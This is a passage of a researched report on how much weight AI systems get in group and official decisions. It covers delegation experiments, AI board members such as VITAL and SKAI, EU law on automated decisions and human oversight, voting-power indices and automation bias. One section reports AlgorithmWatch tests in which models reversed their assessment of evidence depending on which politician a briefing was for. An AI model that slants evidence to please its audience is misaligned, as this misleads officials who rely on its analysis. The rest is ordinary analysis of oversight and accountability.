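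*Choose Your Agent* describes the delegate's gain as significant in its abstract. A gain that large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time, or 10 percent after correcting for the fact that three forms of help were tested at once. The groups without AI also came from an earlier study. In simulations, all-agent groups earned 59.5 percent, less than the 62 percent implied for groups where agents made only about half the offers. Perhaps people and agents complemented each other, but the 8.4-point estimate may also be partly luck.

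Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to a "human filter" on the advice that the adviser and coach give. People who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29 percent of the time, more often to shrink the trade than to enlarge it. Only 30.5 percent of those who used the coach changed their offer after its comments. When accepting or declining an offer, people kept to their first decision 96 percent of the time.

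The trades only partly fit this explanation. Accepted offers made with the adviser's help created almost as much value (3.20 units per trade) as the delegate's (3.29), and there were about as many of them. The larger difference was in the offers people made without AI, which created 3.11 units in delegate games and 2.68 in adviser games. People may have learned from the delegates' bolder offers. Or better bargainers may have been more likely to play for themselves when the only alternative was to hand over the whole move. The adviser also took about ten seconds of a 60-second turn to respond, which left people less time to think about its suggestion.

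It is also uncertain whether people who rejected the delegate gave up any money. In games that offered a delegate, players who never used it to make an offer earned 21.8 percent of the group's possible gains, while those who did earned 20.1 percent. Players without AI in the earlier study earned 17.9 percent. If the other members' agents improve the trades on offer, a player can benefit while keeping control. A group could then earn more if everyone delegated, even though each member has little reason to go first.

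Participants might have chosen differently if they had known how good the AI was. Zhu and colleagues withheld that information, so people had to judge the AI from a few turns of a complicated game.

### How people revise their view of an agent

How quickly people learn from an agent's results affects how soon they delegate to a good one or stop using a bad one. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured this with 240 US adults in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. The participants worked alone, so the experiment covers the decision to delegate but not group behavior.

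Each person was given ten questions in each of three tasks, and for every question chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel plans and 90 percent on questions about pictures. After each question, participants saw the AI's answer and the correct one, then estimated the chance that the AI would get the next question right.

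Biswas and colleagues compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. The size of each revision depends on how firmly someone held the original belief. Suppose you think an AI is right 60 percent of the time, and hold that view as firmly as if you had already seen it answer four questions. If it gets the next one wrong, the rule gives:

new belief = (0.60 × 4 + 0) / (4 + 1) = 0.48

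Bayes' rule would therefore lower your estimate by 12 percentage points. Participants moved in the right direction, but on average only 47 to 52 percent as far as the rule required, so someone in this example would drop by about 6 points, to 54 percent. If the AI instead got nine of the next ten questions right, the rule would raise the estimate from 60 to 81 percent, and a person who moved half as far would reach only about 71.

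To work out how firmly people held their beliefs, the researchers had asked them in advance how a right or wrong answer would change their estimate. People revised their views by less than these predictions implied. However, the predictions were often inconsistent, and the strictest analysis could use fewer than half of the 7,200 trials. Random error in the predictions would also make people look slower to learn than they were, so the true shortfall may be smaller.

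Beliefs about the AI also carried over between unrelated tasks. Someone who finished one task with a 10-point higher opinion of it began the next with an opinion about 3 points higher. An agent that writes good minutes could therefore gain some undeserved trust as a negotiator.

People delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. The published estimates imply that a 10-point rise in belief in the AI increased the odds of delegating by about 21 percent, while a 10-point rise in self-confidence reduced them by about 14 percent. Biswas and colleagues describe belief in the AI as the main influence, but the two effects are fairly close in size.

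### AI representatives for voters

Agents could play a similar role in elections. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. Many never vote, and an AI agent could vote for each of them based on information about their views. The examples below use invented numbers, so they are not evidence of what residents would choose.

Suppose a town of 1,000 residents must choose between a park and a cycle lane. Only 400 people vote, and the park wins by 220 to 180. Of the 600 who don't vote, 270 would prefer the park and 330 the cycle lane. If everyone had voted, the cycle lane would have won by 510 to 490. Agents that perfectly represented the non-voters would produce the same result.

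Now suppose that each agent votes as its owner would have done 80 percent of the time, with mistakes equally likely in both directions. The agents cast 318 votes for the cycle lane and 282 for the park. The park wins by 502 to 498, and it would also have won if the agents had not voted. Random mistakes shrink the margin among the votes the agents cast. If *p* is the agents' accuracy, a true margin of 60 votes becomes 60 × (2*p* − 1), so the agents need to be more than 83 percent accurate to overcome the park's lead of 40 among the other votes.

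Mistakes that favour one side are more dangerous. Suppose the non-voters are evenly split, 300 to 300, and the agents wrongly assign 21 of the park's supporters to the cycle lane. The cycle lane then wins by 501 to 499, although most residents prefer the park. If all the agents use the same language model, they could plausibly share a small bias like this, and checking a few of them might not reveal it.

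An agent also has to decide what someone's absence means. A resident may stay at home because they have no preference, trust their neighbours to decide, or object to both projects. In each case, a vote for either project would misrepresent them.

Agents would represent people better if their owners took the time to instruct and check them. Lenaerts makes a similar point about the collective-risk experiments, warning that delegation works only if people keep thinking about how they configure their agents. Simple game theory suggests that many voters would not bother. Suppose that your preferred project is worth £100 more to you than the alternative, and that an evening spent checking your agent would raise the chance that it votes correctly from 70 to 90 percent. The effort pays off only if your vote decides the result:

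value of checking = £100 × 0.20 × chance that one vote decides

If each of the other voters is equally likely to vote either way, your vote decides the result 37.5 percent of the time in a committee of five, which makes the evening worth £7.50. Among 1,001 voters, the chance is about 2.5 percent and the evening is worth about 50 pence. Other people who want the same project would benefit from your effort without sharing the work, as free riders do in the collective-risk dilemma.

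People who do make the effort to instruct their agents could gain a large advantage. Suppose 600 residents favour the park but neglect their agents, which vote as their residents want 70 percent of the time, while 401 favour the cycle lane and have agents that do so 95 percent of the time. The cycle lane would win by about 561 votes to 440 because its supporters had instructed their agents better, even though every resident had one agent and one vote.

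## Boards, governments and laws that set the AI's role

A few companies and governments have announced that an AI agent holds a board seat or heads a ministry. The agent's power also depends on company law, on who can remove the agent, and on whether anyone counts its vote, so the announcement alone doesn't establish what power it has.

### VITAL at Deep Knowledge Ventures

The most often repeated case is VITAL, a program that assessed biotechnology companies for Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital fund. The claim that VITAL had a vote comes from the fund's press release *Deep Knowledge Venture's Appoints Intelligent Investment Analysis Software VITAL as Board Member* (13 May 2014), issued eight days after the fund licensed the program. The fund hoped the software would one day allocate investments by itself, and announced that the partners had "indicated their goal by giving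 the software an equal vote on investment decisions". That wording suggests the vote was partly a statement of ambition.

Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* described the algorithm, VITAL, as the board's sixth member, voting like the others, which would have given it about 17 percent of the votes. But Governance Intelligence's *Appointing AI to your board* (2014) reported that VITAL supplied its analysis before the board made a decision, as an adviser would. The appointment was also good publicity for the software. Aging Analytics launched VITAL at the same time, under licence from a Moscow research centre that Dmitry Kaminskiy, the fund's senior partner, had co-founded.

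Hong Kong law did not recognise an AI as a director. According to Duke University's *When Machines Call the Shots* (2023), the fund therefore treated VITAL as a board member with "observer status". Kaminskiy used the same phrase in an interview reposted as Appier's *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom*. He also said the board had agreed not to make any positive investment decision unless VITAL corroborated it. Board Agenda's *No time to waste to regulate AI on the board* (2024) dates that statement to 2017.

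An observer with that power could have more influence than a member with one vote in six. Suppose each of the five partners is equally likely to favour or oppose an investment, and approval takes more than half the votes. As a sixth voter, VITAL decides the result only when exactly three partners are in favour, which happens 31 percent of the time. With a veto, it decides whenever three or more are in favour, which happens 50 percent of the time, and it can block an investment that all five want. VITAL could not force an investment, however, and the partners could have dropped the agreement whenever they liked.

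Later accounts often repeat the voting claim without this history. The International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members* credits VITAL with helping to save the fund from collapse and earning "actual voting rights", although the fund announced the vote at the start, before VITAL had any record on the board. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* also mentions full voting power but concludes that VITAL was really a faster data analyst. No known minutes or tallies show VITAL casting a vote. The evidence supports the view that the fund announced a vote for VITAL, that VITAL was legally an observer, and that it had an informal veto by 2017.

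The evidence for VITAL's success also comes from the fund. Kaminskiy said the fund would have gone under without the program because it would have invested in "overhyped projects". In August 2019, *At the crossroads of people and technology* (Landenberger, 2019) reported that the fund still credited VITAL with making better decisions than its human colleagues. Neither account includes an independent comparison.

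### SKAI at Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund

The case of Samruk-Kazyna, the fund that holds Kazakhstan's main state companies, is better documented. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) presented SKAI as a "digital independent member" of its board with voting rights. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model and draws on the board's decisions since 2008. Marabai (2025) reported in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that SKAI could vote on strategic, financial and governance questions.

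Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of the fund's annual report for 2025, confirms that SKAI joined the board on 26 September 2025 and took part in six of the next seven meetings. The board decides by simple majority, but the report doesn't show how any member voted, so it can't establish whether SKAI's vote ever changed a result. Committees examine many questions before the full board votes, and SKAI sat on neither the audit committee nor the nomination and remuneration committee.

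The fund also counts SKAI differently in different documents. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, a page in its sustainability report, lists eight members, four of them independent directors. All four are people, and the page lists SKAI simply as a member, although its announced title included the word "independent".

SKAI's share of the votes has changed without anyone deciding to change it. SKAI joined a board with six human members, so it had one vote in seven, or 14.3 percent. A presidential official joined in December 2025, which cut SKAI's share to 12.5 percent. He left in March 2026 and another official took the seat in April, so the share rose and then fell again. An organisation that gives an AI a seat sets the AI's share of the votes by deciding how many people to appoint.

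SKAI's legal position is doubtful. Kazakhstan's law *On joint stock companies*, as it stood in September 2025, allows only individuals to be board members, and Samruk-Kazyna states that it selects its directors in accordance with this law. A separate law governs the fund, and an exception there or a later amendment could make the appointment valid. Without one, if SKAI voted with the majority in a 4–3 decision, an opponent could argue that the decision lacked a valid majority because only three of the six human members supported it.

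The other directors can outvote SKAI, and the government can remove it. The government is the fund's only shareholder, so it elects the board, and company law lets it end any member's term early. The prime minister chairs the board. People also control what SKAI works on. Vyacheslav Polovinko, a media analyst interviewed by Fergana News, said that people write its prompts and that the public will never see them. If those prompts come from the management SKAI is meant to supervise, it would not be independent in any useful sense.

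SKAI presented procurement figures at its first board meeting, in October 2025. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), the fund's purchases from domestic producers had grown by 75 percent in a year, from 411 to 721 billion tenge. The same account gives 414 contracts with 516 producers for the earlier year. This is unlikely to be right unless many producers shared contracts, though whoever wrote the account, rather than SKAI, may have made the mistake. The account describes SKAI's presentation but no vote.

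SKAI has kept its seat and was still listed in August 2026 on a second page of the fund's website, also called Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*. The fund now also uses the name SKAI for a group-wide set of AI assistants covering areas such as procurement, finance and safety. According to the annual report, the board uses AI to process information and prepare recommendations, which sounds much more like advice than an equal part in decisions.

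Other companies have mostly given AI a role without a vote. The Abu Dhabi group International Holding Company appointed a system called Aiden Insight as a non-voting observer in 2024. BasisPoint Insight's *Can a Machine Fulfil a Director's Fiduciary Duty* reports that Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, introduced an AI as a member of its investment committee in 2026, and that Lloyds Banking Group adopted a "board bot" that reviews confidential papers and prepares agendas. Board Agenda notes that the law in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia allows only natural persons to be directors. An AI that prepares the agenda may still have considerable influence, because directors rarely decide questions that are not on it.

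### Diella and the ministers who use chatbots

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system, as the minister who would handle public procurement. BasisPoint Insight describes this as a formal appointment as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, but the presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Under the decree, a person therefore answers for what Diella does and can presumably change it or switch it off.

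Marsh (2026), in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, describes Diella as designed to handle public procurement. There is no sign that Diella casts a counted vote in the cabinet, but it could be influential without one. It would control procurement almost completely if it picked the winner of every tender and officials merely signed the contracts, whereas officials would still choose among the bids if it only checked that they were complete. Diella's title is compatible with either role. Marsh also mentions a lawsuit alleging that Diella uses an Albanian actress's likeness without her consent.

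Marsh is more concerned with AI that has no official role. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spends one or two hours a day using a chatbot to structure his thoughts. When Marsh's organisation, AlgorithmWatch, filed a freedom of information request for his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. The two statements are consistent only if he used the chatbot for thinking unrelated to his work as minister.

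AlgorithmWatch also ran small tests using requests like those officials might write. Telling a model which politician a briefing was for could reverse its assessment of the evidence, even when the request asked for an evidence-based answer. The tests suggest that an AI can affect a minister's view of a question before any formal decision begins, and no register of votes or seats would record that influence. The tests do not show how often such reversals happen in government.

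### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on the person, such as the refusal of a loan. Organisations may still make such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. If organisations rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

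Read literally, "solely" would exempt an AI with even 99 percent of the weight, so a company could avoid the rule by paying someone to approve every result. European data protection authorities rejected that approach in guidelines revised in 2018. Under those guidelines, a human's involvement counts only if that person has the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay and sends the scores to lenders. After a lender refused an applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for details of the score, and SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms. If the lender alone had made the decision, the score was merely preparation for that decision and Article 22 did not apply to it.

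The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. A lender usually can't explain how an agency arrived at a score, and the agency would have had no duty to explain it if scoring did not count as a decision. They left the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

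SCHUFA's score had no formal weight in the lender's decision, but under the ruling it can count as the decision because of how lenders use it. The score worked much like VITAL's reported veto, since a low score could stop a loan but a good one did not guarantee approval.

The Court did not define "strongly" by a number, and a high rate of agreement with the score is not enough to measure it. Suppose two loan officers each refuse 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. Without seeing the scores, the first would have refused 90 of them and the second only 40. The scores changed few of the first officer's decisions but more than half of the second's, so only the second clearly depends on them, even though both officers have the same rate of agreement. To tell them apart, a regulator would need to know how each officer decides without the score, for example from a trial in which some files omit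 it.

Article 22 also protects only the individuals that organisations make decisions about. It would cover an AI that rejects a job applicant, but not normally SKAI's vote on a bond issue or VITAL's opinion of a biotechnology company. A board could therefore let an AI make its investment decisions alone without breaching this rule, although the directors might still be responsible under company law.

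### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit and access to public benefits. Mark and Morison (2025) note in *Governing AI Decision‐Making* that a system's part in decision-making helps determine whether it is high-risk. Under Article 6, a system on the Act's list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. A listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. "Materially influence" is again a test of what the AI does in practice, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for it.

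Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and stop it. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output in any case. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

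Article 14 also requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Holbrook's participants had the final say in the drone simulation and still abandoned most of the answers that the robot disputed, so people who can overrule an AI do not always do so. The article covers what overseers must be able to do, but does not set how often they should disagree with the AI.

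When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, one provision requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The provision sets how many people must check the match but doesn't assign anyone a percentage of the decision. Each of them can veto action by rejecting the match.

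These oversight duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), the high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. The delay fits Mark and Morison's 2025 argument that the United States, the EU and China were all softening their rules to encourage innovation.

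### A test of reliance and a fixed percentage

Article 22, the SCHUFA ruling and Article 14 set no limit on the AI's weight in a decision, and none of them cites research on how much weight people will accept. Automation bias is a finding from psychology, but it concerns how people use machines, not how much weight they want machines to have. Deep Knowledge Ventures and Samruk-Kazyna also cited no evidence on acceptance when they announced their AI board members. The AI members' shares, one in six and one in seven, followed from the number of seats.

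A fixed limit and a test of reliance can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. A rule might cap the AI's weight at 30 percent of a weighted average. In the example of the two job candidates, an AI with that weight overturns the human choice whenever its margin is more than 2.33 times the human's. An AI with 40 percent needs a margin more than 1.5 times the human's.

| Arrangement | Under a 30 percent cap | Under a test of reliance |
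|---|---|---|
| AI has 30 percent, and its margins are always three times the committee's | Allowed | Probably fails, because the AI wins every disagreement |
| AI has 40 percent, and its margins are never larger than the committee's | Forbidden | Probably passes, because the AI never overturns the committee |
| AI has no formal weight, but a lender refuses nearly everyone with a low score | Allowed | Likely to fail, as in the SCHUFA case |

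The second column follows from the numbers, while the third is a judgement. Courts have not ruled on the first two arrangements. A committee that scores every candidate carefully might persuade a judge that it had not relied strongly on the AI, even if the committee lost each time.

That uncertainty comes from judging the AI's role by what happens in practice. A company can check a 30 percent cap before it switches the system on, and an auditor can confirm it by reading the formula. A test of reliance requires somebody to collect the AI's recommendations, people's own first judgements and the final decisions, then wait for enough disagreements to see who prevails. Samruk-Kazyna's annual report gives the number of meetings SKAI took part in but none of these, so even a reader who knows SKAI's exact share of the votes can't tell how far the board relies on it.

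## From an accepted share to a fixed rule

Managers in the 2021 studies became less accepting of a machine once it held more than about 30 percent of the weight. An organisation that wrote 30 percent into its rules would not know from the survey figure how often an AI with that share would change a decision, or whether the group would decide well.

### Votes and voting power

If the AI has 30 percent of the weight in a weighted average and raises its score for a candidate by 10 points, the combined score rises by 3 points, however many people share the other 70 percent.

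In a vote, the same share of the weight can give the AI no influence or a great deal. Suppose a proposal passes when its supporters hold more than half the weight. If one human holds 70 percent and the AI holds 30, the human decides every vote. But if two humans hold 35 percent each and the AI holds 30, any two of the three can pass a proposal, so the AI has as much power as either human.

Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, introduced a measure of voting power now called the Banzhaf index. It goes through every possible combination of yes and no votes and counts those in which a voter could change the outcome by changing their own vote. If an AI has 30 percent of the weight and two humans have 35 percent each, the humans can vote in four ways, and the AI decides the outcome in the two where they disagree. Its voting power is therefore 50 percent. The table applies this method with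 the AI's weight fixed at 30 percent.

| How humans share the other 70 percent | How often the AI's vote decides |
|---|---|
| One human with 70 | 0% |
| One with 40 and two with 15 each | 25% |
| Two with 35 each | 50% |
| Five with 14 each | 63% |
| Seventy with 1 each | More than 99.9% |

In the second row, each human with 15 percent also decides 25 percent of the time, so the AI has twice their weight but no more power. A small change in weights can also take away all of the AI's power. If two humans hold 49 and 21 percent, the AI is as powerful as either of them, but it has no power if they hold 51 and 19. *Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms* (2015), an overview of ways to combine machine classifiers, warns that a slight change in weights can make some voters irrelevant.

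Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, argue that researchers have often confused influence over a decision with a share of a fixed prize. Unlike shares of a prize, voters' influence need not add up to 100 percent. If three voters hold 35, 35 and 30 percent of the weight, each has a voting power of 50 percent under majority rule. If the rules require unanimity, each has only 25 percent, although the weights are the same. An organisation therefore can't hand out 30 percent of the influence over a vote as it would 30 percent of a budget.

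The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, as if each person tossed a coin. Seventy coin tosses rarely split more unevenly than 50 to 20, so under this assumption the AI in the last row almost always decides. But colleagues often agree, and once 51 of the 70 vote the same way, the AI can't change the result. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* criticises the index on these grounds. Banzhaf stresses that it measures the power built into the rules, not a voter's actual chance of deciding a particular election. An organisation can use the index to spot a badly designed rule in advance, but it would need records of real votes to learn how often the AI decides.

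The Jinan students considered an AI whose scores would be averaged with a human's, so their answers are weak evidence about how many votes an AI should have on a board.

### How much weight accuracy justifies

An AI's share can be acceptable to everyone and still lead to poor decisions. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, asked how a group with a common goal should decide when its members differ in ability. Suppose that there are two options, each equally likely to be right beforehand, and that members make mistakes independently. The group is then most likely to be right if it takes a weighted majority vote and gives each member this weight:

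weight = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the member's chance of being right and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula comes from the way independent evidence combines. An AI that is right 90 percent of the time is right nine times for each time it is wrong, so its vote for an option multiplies the odds of that option by 9. The vote of a human who is right 70 percent of the time multiplies them by 7/3, or about 2.3. Two such humans who disagree with the AI multiply the odds against its option by about 5.4, which is less than 9, so the group should still follow the AI. Three multiply them by about 12.7, so the group should follow the humans. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a group can simply add up the weights.

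The AI's weight is about 2.20 and each human's is about 0.85. In a group with one human, the AI's best share is therefore 2.20/(2.20 + 0.85), or 72 percent. With five humans, its best share is 34 percent, and its vote determines the outcome only when the humans split three to two. The table compares the best weights with a fixed rule that gives the AI 30 percent and divides the rest equally among the humans.

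| Number of humans | AI's best share | Group is right with the best weights | Group is right with the AI at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 90% | 70% |
| 2 | 56% | 90% | 87% |
| 3 | 46% | 91% | 91% |
| 5 | 34% | 93% | 93% |
| 10 | 21% | 96% | 94% |

An AI share of 30 percent is far too low in a group with one human and too high in a group with ten. With three or five humans, it works as well as the best weights because it produces the same winner in every case. With five humans, any AI share between about 17 and 37 percent would produce the same winners.

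Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, point out that a member's best weight depends only on that member's own accuracy, while the power that weight brings depends on everyone else's weight. The same AI might therefore decide every vote in one group and have no effect in another. Their examples also show why a group shouldn't ignore its weaker members. In one group of five, two members are right 90 percent of the time and the other three are right 60 percent of the time. An equal vote is right 87.7 percent of the time, which is worse than following one of the best members. Giving the two best members a third of the weight each, and the others a ninth each, raises the figure to 92.7 percent. With these weights, the weaker members affect the result only when the best two disagree.

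The formula requires a group to know how accurate its members are. Shapley and Grofman suggest using members' past results or, where there are none, their ratings of one another. A rough estimate is sometimes enough. If five humans are each right 70 percent of the time and the AI is right between 70 and about 93 percent of the time, the AI's vote should decide the outcome only when the humans split three to two. If the AI is paired with one such human, the group needs to know only which of the two is more accurate, because the one with more weight always wins.

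### When members make the same mistakes

Suppose the group of five humans adds two more copies of its AI. If the copies made independent mistakes, the formula would give all three a combined weight of 6.6, compared with 4.2 for the humans, so the AIs would outvote the humans whenever they agreed. But if they run on the same model and always give the same answer, the extra copies add no new evidence. The group would always follow the model and be right 90 percent of the time, down from 93 percent with a single copy.

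Shapley and Grofman recommend treating members as a bloc when their mistakes are related. The group works out the bloc's overall accuracy and gives it one weight. Here the three copies would share the 34 percent that one AI should have, or about 11 percent each. Three different models could warrant more, but only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

The same problem affects people. If all five humans consult the same chatbot before voting, their answers will partly repeat the chatbot's mistakes, so the group has fewer independent judgements than members. An AI trained on a company's past decisions may also have learned mistakes that the company's managers still make.

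Agreement can even be evidence against an answer. Shapley and Grofman give an extreme example in which one of three voters is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which, so if all three agree, they are all wrong. They then combine three such groups, with each voter right 60 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among all nine is right 88.6 percent of the time. If each group votes separately and the majority of groups wins, the result is right 90.5 percent of the time, which no weighting of the nine votes can match. How a group organises its votes can therefore matter more than how much weight each voter gets.

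### Whether people and AI do better together

Real teams rarely combine judgements by a formula. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared people working with AI against people alone, and against either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. They measured the differences with Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples.

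People working with AI did better than people alone (0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.23). When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 but better than people alone by 0.74.

One experiment they discuss used AI systems that were equally accurate at different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55 percent accurate and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached only 69 percent. In identifying birds, people alone were 81 percent accurate, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent.

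No fixed weighting of the two votes could have produced that 90 percent. Whenever the human and the AI disagreed, the vote with more weight would have decided the answer, so the pair could have reached 81 percent at best. People must have chosen well when to follow the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at making that choice. In the review task, people would have done better to follow the AI every time.

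In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the pooled results don't show what formal share an AI should have. They suggest that human control reduces accuracy most where the AI is stronger, and a low cap on the AI's weight would probably do the same. The standard in each experiment is the better performer's result, so chance differences may make it slightly too high when the human and the AI perform about equally well.

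The type of task also mattered. The combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.27 when people chose among fixed options, and better by 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. Chance could explain the gain, but not the difference between the two types of task.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies. They found much the same pattern:

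| People and AI together, compared with | Mostly older AI, 2024 | Generative AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The 2026 analysis includes 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 of them include a measurement of the AI alone and so contribute to the second row. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and acknowledge that the agents could have missed studies or misread statistics. Results varied so widely in both analyses that neither average can predict how a particular team will do.

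Teams did better in the 2026 analysis when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Dividing the work may not have caused the improvement, since these experiments may have differed from the others in other ways. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments that assigned separate parts in advance, too few for a clear result. If dividing the work does help, a hiring committee might gain more by having an AI check qualifications while people conduct the interviews than by adjusting the weight of two overall scores, and it wouldn't need to choose a percentage.

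### When the human majority is only on paper

A formal share also assumes that the human judgements are really human. Suppose that a rule gives a manager 70 percent of the weight and an AI 30 percent, but that the manager sees the AI's scores first and moves 40 percent of the way towards them. The AI then has its own 30 percent plus 40 percent of the manager's 70:

0.30 + (0.70 × 0.40) = 0.58

The AI's effective weight is 58 percent. In the earlier example of two candidates, that is enough to turn B's narrow win into an 88.7 to 81.3 win for A. Having people record their own scores before they see the AI's would avoid this and also show how often they change their minds.

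People don't always defer to an algorithm, however. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, looked for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants acted as members of a school board and had to choose which of three teachers would lose their job. They saw a written evaluation of each teacher and a score predicting the teacher's performance, which supposedly came from either an algorithm or human consultants. The instructions described the score as 95 percent accurate, but the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation.

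| Participants | Dismissed the teacher with the algorithm's lowest score | Dismissed the teacher with the consultants' lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most participants overrode the score, whoever had produced it. Civil servants were less willing to follow the algorithm than the consultants. Officials may still be prone to automation bias, because the written evaluation gave participants an obvious reason to doubt the score, while an official with hundreds of files may have no such warning. The decision was also hypothetical, and no group decided without a score, so the experiments can't show how much the score affected people's choices.

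The experiments also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname instead of a typical Dutch one. Among citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3 percent dismissed this teacher when the surname was Moroccan and 8.6 percent when it was Dutch. The difference was significant only under a lenient statistical test. Getting the advice from an algorithm instead of consultants did not remove the bias or clearly make it worse.

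Civil servants showed the opposite pattern, dismissing 5.0 percent of teachers with the Moroccan name and 8.3 percent of those with the Dutch one. They answered in February 2021, weeks after a scandal over childcare benefits had brought down the Dutch government. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and had wrongly accused many families of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination and to biased algorithms. Among civil servants who didn't know that public bodies used algorithms, responses to the algorithm's advice and to the consultants' advice did not clearly differ.

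In the scandal, tax officials checked the flagged applications by hand. The Dutch data protection authority found that both the algorithm's selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory. Human review did not protect the families, because the officials' biases reinforced the algorithm's.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also describe research by Stevenson (2018) on Kentucky, which in 2011 required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Releases rose at first, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were also more likely to override a low score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white one. The requirement stayed the same, but the score's influence seems to have varied over time and between defendants. A fixed percentage would hide these differences if officials could adjust their own judgements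 to offset the AI's.

### The case for a fixed limit

A fixed limit still has practical advantages. Employees, applicants and auditors can understand it, and nobody has to argue about whether a decision is serious enough to need more human control. It can also make clear who is responsible. If one human has 70 percent of the votes, that person decides every case and can be asked to justify each decision. Responsibility is less clear with a weighted average, because a committee that preferred one candidate may have to appoint another when the AI's scores change the result.

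The strongest reason for a fixed limit is that it makes an organisation notice when it gives an AI more power. A larger role is tempting once an AI has performed well for six months, especially if it also saves money. If the limit is part of the rules, somebody has to propose and defend any change. But the limit controls only the AI's formal weight, so it won't stop staff from copying the AI's scores into their own forms.

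To work as intended, a limit on the AI's share also has to state whether the AI votes or contributes to an average, and how many people take part. It should set a common scale for scores, count copies of the same model as one participant, and require people to judge before they see the AI's answer. The organisation could then choose a share that suits the group's size and accuracy, and would have little reason to copy 30 percent from a survey. The survey figure would still be useful as a warning that many managers may object to a larger share.

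### Rules that depend on the decision

An organisation could instead vary the AI's role with the stakes. People tend to want less AI in serious decisions, but giving it a smaller share is not always safest. Shapley and Grofman show that when a group has a reason to favour one option, such as keeping a constitution unchanged, it should require more than half the weight to choose the other option, without changing the members' relative weights.

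Suppose the AI and the five humans from the earlier example must decide whether to approve a risky operation, and a wrong approval would be 20 times as bad as a wrong refusal. They should approve it only if the odds that approval is right are better than 20 to 1, which requires about 73 percent of the weight to be in favour. If the AI and three humans are in favour and two humans are against, the odds are 9 × 2.33, or 21 to 1, so the operation is approved. If all five humans are in favour and the AI is against, the odds are only about 8 to 1, so it is refused.

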